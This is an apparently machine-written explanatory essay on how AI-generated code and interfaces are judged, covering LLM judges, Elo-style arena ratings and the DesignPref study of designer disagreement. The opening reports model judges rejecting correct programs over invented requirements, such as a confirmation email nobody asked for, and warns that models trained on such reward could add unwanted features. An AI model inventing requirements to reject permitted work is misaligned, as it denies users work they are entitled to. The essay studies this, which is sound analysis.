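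Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 mistaken rejections. Nearly half were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were based on invented requirements. For instance, a model might reject the clinic's booking function because it doesn't send a confirmation email, even though nobody asked for one.

Such a judge could still be a useful source of reward, because it accepts correct programs more often than faulty ones. But asking it for explanations and fixes weakens the signal. When GPT-4o gave only verdicts on HumanEval, it accepted 74% of the correct programs and 2% of the faulty ones, a difference of about 71 percentage points. When it also gave explanations and fixes, it accepted 27% of the correct programs and none of the faulty ones, a difference of 27 points. Invented requirements are the bigger danger, because a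 model trained on this reward could learn to add features that nobody wants.

None of the five models is current, and the programs were short functions. Some of the descriptions may have been vague enough to make a rejection reasonable. A modern coding agent can run a program to test a suspicion, which should prevent many false claims about the program's logic. But the agent can't find out whether the client wanted a confirmation email by running the program.

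### How votes become ratings

The best-known measurements of interface design come from public voting sites, such as Design Arena and the web section of Code Arena, which belongs to the group behind LMArena. In the original Chatbot Arena, as Willison describes it, a visitor enters a request, the site sends it to two anonymous models chosen at random, and the visitor picks the better response. The site then uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. When the request is for an interface, the responses are working pages.

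In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings predict 50%, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64%. After each vote, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number:

change in A's rating = K × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. If K is 20, a model with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points for a win and drops about 13 for a loss. A site can also calculate all the ratings at once by finding the set that best fits all the votes.

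A rating compares a model only with the other models on the site, so a lead of 100 points could separate two models that both design well or two that both design badly. But old models can stay on the site, so we can tell from the ratings whether visitors prefer newer ones, and evidently they do. In late 2025, Peng and colleagues chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the screens in *DesignPref* because both did well on WebDev Arena, the earlier name of the site's web section. By mid-2026, one programmer who follows the site reported that Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 were about level at the top. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the leaders have probably changed.

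Disagreement about taste limits the lead a model can get. If visitors to a voting site disagree as much as the designers in *DesignPref* did, even a model whose page the majority prefers every time will win only about 75% of the votes, a lead of about 190 points. A model that wins 55% of the votes leads by 35 points. A small lead can therefore reflect a real improvement in design, but it takes many votes to detect.

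### What the votes leave out

A vote usually records a first impression. A visitor can see at once that a page is colourful and well spaced, but may vote without cancelling an appointment, opening the page on a phone or using it daily for a month. The visitor has no reason to read the code either. Models could therefore gain votes through decoration that makes a page worse to work with.

The ratings also depend on who votes. Willison describes Chatbot Arena's users as a large community of model enthusiasts, which probably includes few elderly patients. Suppose one model's pages win 80% of the votes from people who like dense, dark designs and 30% from everyone else. If the two groups are equally large, the model wins 55% overall. If the first group shrinks to 30% of voters, the model wins 45% and falls behind its rival, even though the pages haven't changed.

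Programmers who discuss the site point out that many visitors ask for a complete game from a single prompt, which is rare in ordinary programming work. A developer that wants a higher rating can train its model on such requests and on the visual style that wins votes. This training would reward design directly and might improve the model's pages, but the improvement might not extend to ordinary software such as a clinic's calendar.

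Developers can also gain points through luck. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest rating. If random error typically moves each rating by 10 points, the released version's rating will on average be about 15 points too high. Anyone who uses published ratings to measure progress will then mistake some of that luck for better design.

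### Making an interface and judging one

A model that makes attractive pages may not be good at recognising them. To test this, Peng and colleagues had four vision-language models predict which of two screens a particular designer had preferred. In one version, each model also received eight of that designer's earlier choices.

| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with eight examples |
|---|---|---|
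| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54.8% | 56.2% |

These results are poor, since guessing would be right half the time, but no judge could do very well without knowing the individual designer's preferences. The designers disagreed so much that always choosing the majority's favourite would match one designer's choice at most about 75% of the time. GPT-5 got less than a third of the way from 50% to that limit. It also agreed with designers less often than they agreed with each other, which was on 62.4% of the pairs.

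GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the better models at making interfaces, but neither could reliably predict a designer's preferences among screens the two models had made. Their skill at making interfaces therefore can't depend much on choosing accurately between close alternatives. It may come from good examples in pretraining and fine-tuning, or from rewards that somebody else supplied.

Model judges do better when the differences between pages are larger or the standard is clearer. GPT-5's scores helped Xiao and colleagues' small models make better pages, and Yang, Hong and colleagues' trained judge could reliably tell which copy of a page was closer to the original. So a model judge may be able to teach a weak model to make decent pages but be much less useful for improving one that already designs well. Peng and colleagues also mention an earlier benchmark that found only moderate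 agreement between such judges and people.

Training on one designer's choices helped a little in predicting that designer's taste. UIClip, a small model built for judging interfaces, rose from 55.1% to 60.2% accuracy after training on 360 such choices, the best result in the study and ahead of much larger models. But the tests used only 120 pairs per designer, so differences of a point or two between methods may be due to chance.

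### How far designers agree

*DesignPref* also shows why a numerical score for taste can mislead. The designers could rate one screen as "better" or "much better" than the other. When Peng and colleagues counted these as different answers, agreement between two designers fell from 62.4% to 38.6%. One designer chose "much better" in fewer than 1% of comparisons, and another chose it in 94%. If a developer averages such ratings into a reward, designers who choose "much better" more often will have more influence.

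Designers agreed more on the kinds of screen where they more often answered "much better", with a correlation of 0.77 across 20 kinds. This suggests that designers share some standards and that a single score can measure them when one screen is clearly worse. The score means less when the screens are closer in quality, as they usually are when comparing two leading models.

The designers' written reasons are consistent with this. In 1,378 explanations, they most often mentioned a clean, readable layout, followed by clear buttons for the main actions. When both screens were already readable, they often chose the one that looked more modern and polished. Early progress in interface design may therefore consist largely of fixing faults that nearly everyone dislikes, while later progress may depend more on whose taste a developer chooses to reward.

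Some of the disagreement may be about requirements rather than taste. For example, how much the clinic's page should show at once depends on who uses it. An elderly patient who books twice a year probably needs a single prominent button, while a receptionist who books all day probably needs many options in view. A model could find out who uses the page by asking the manager, but not by comparing two pictures of it.
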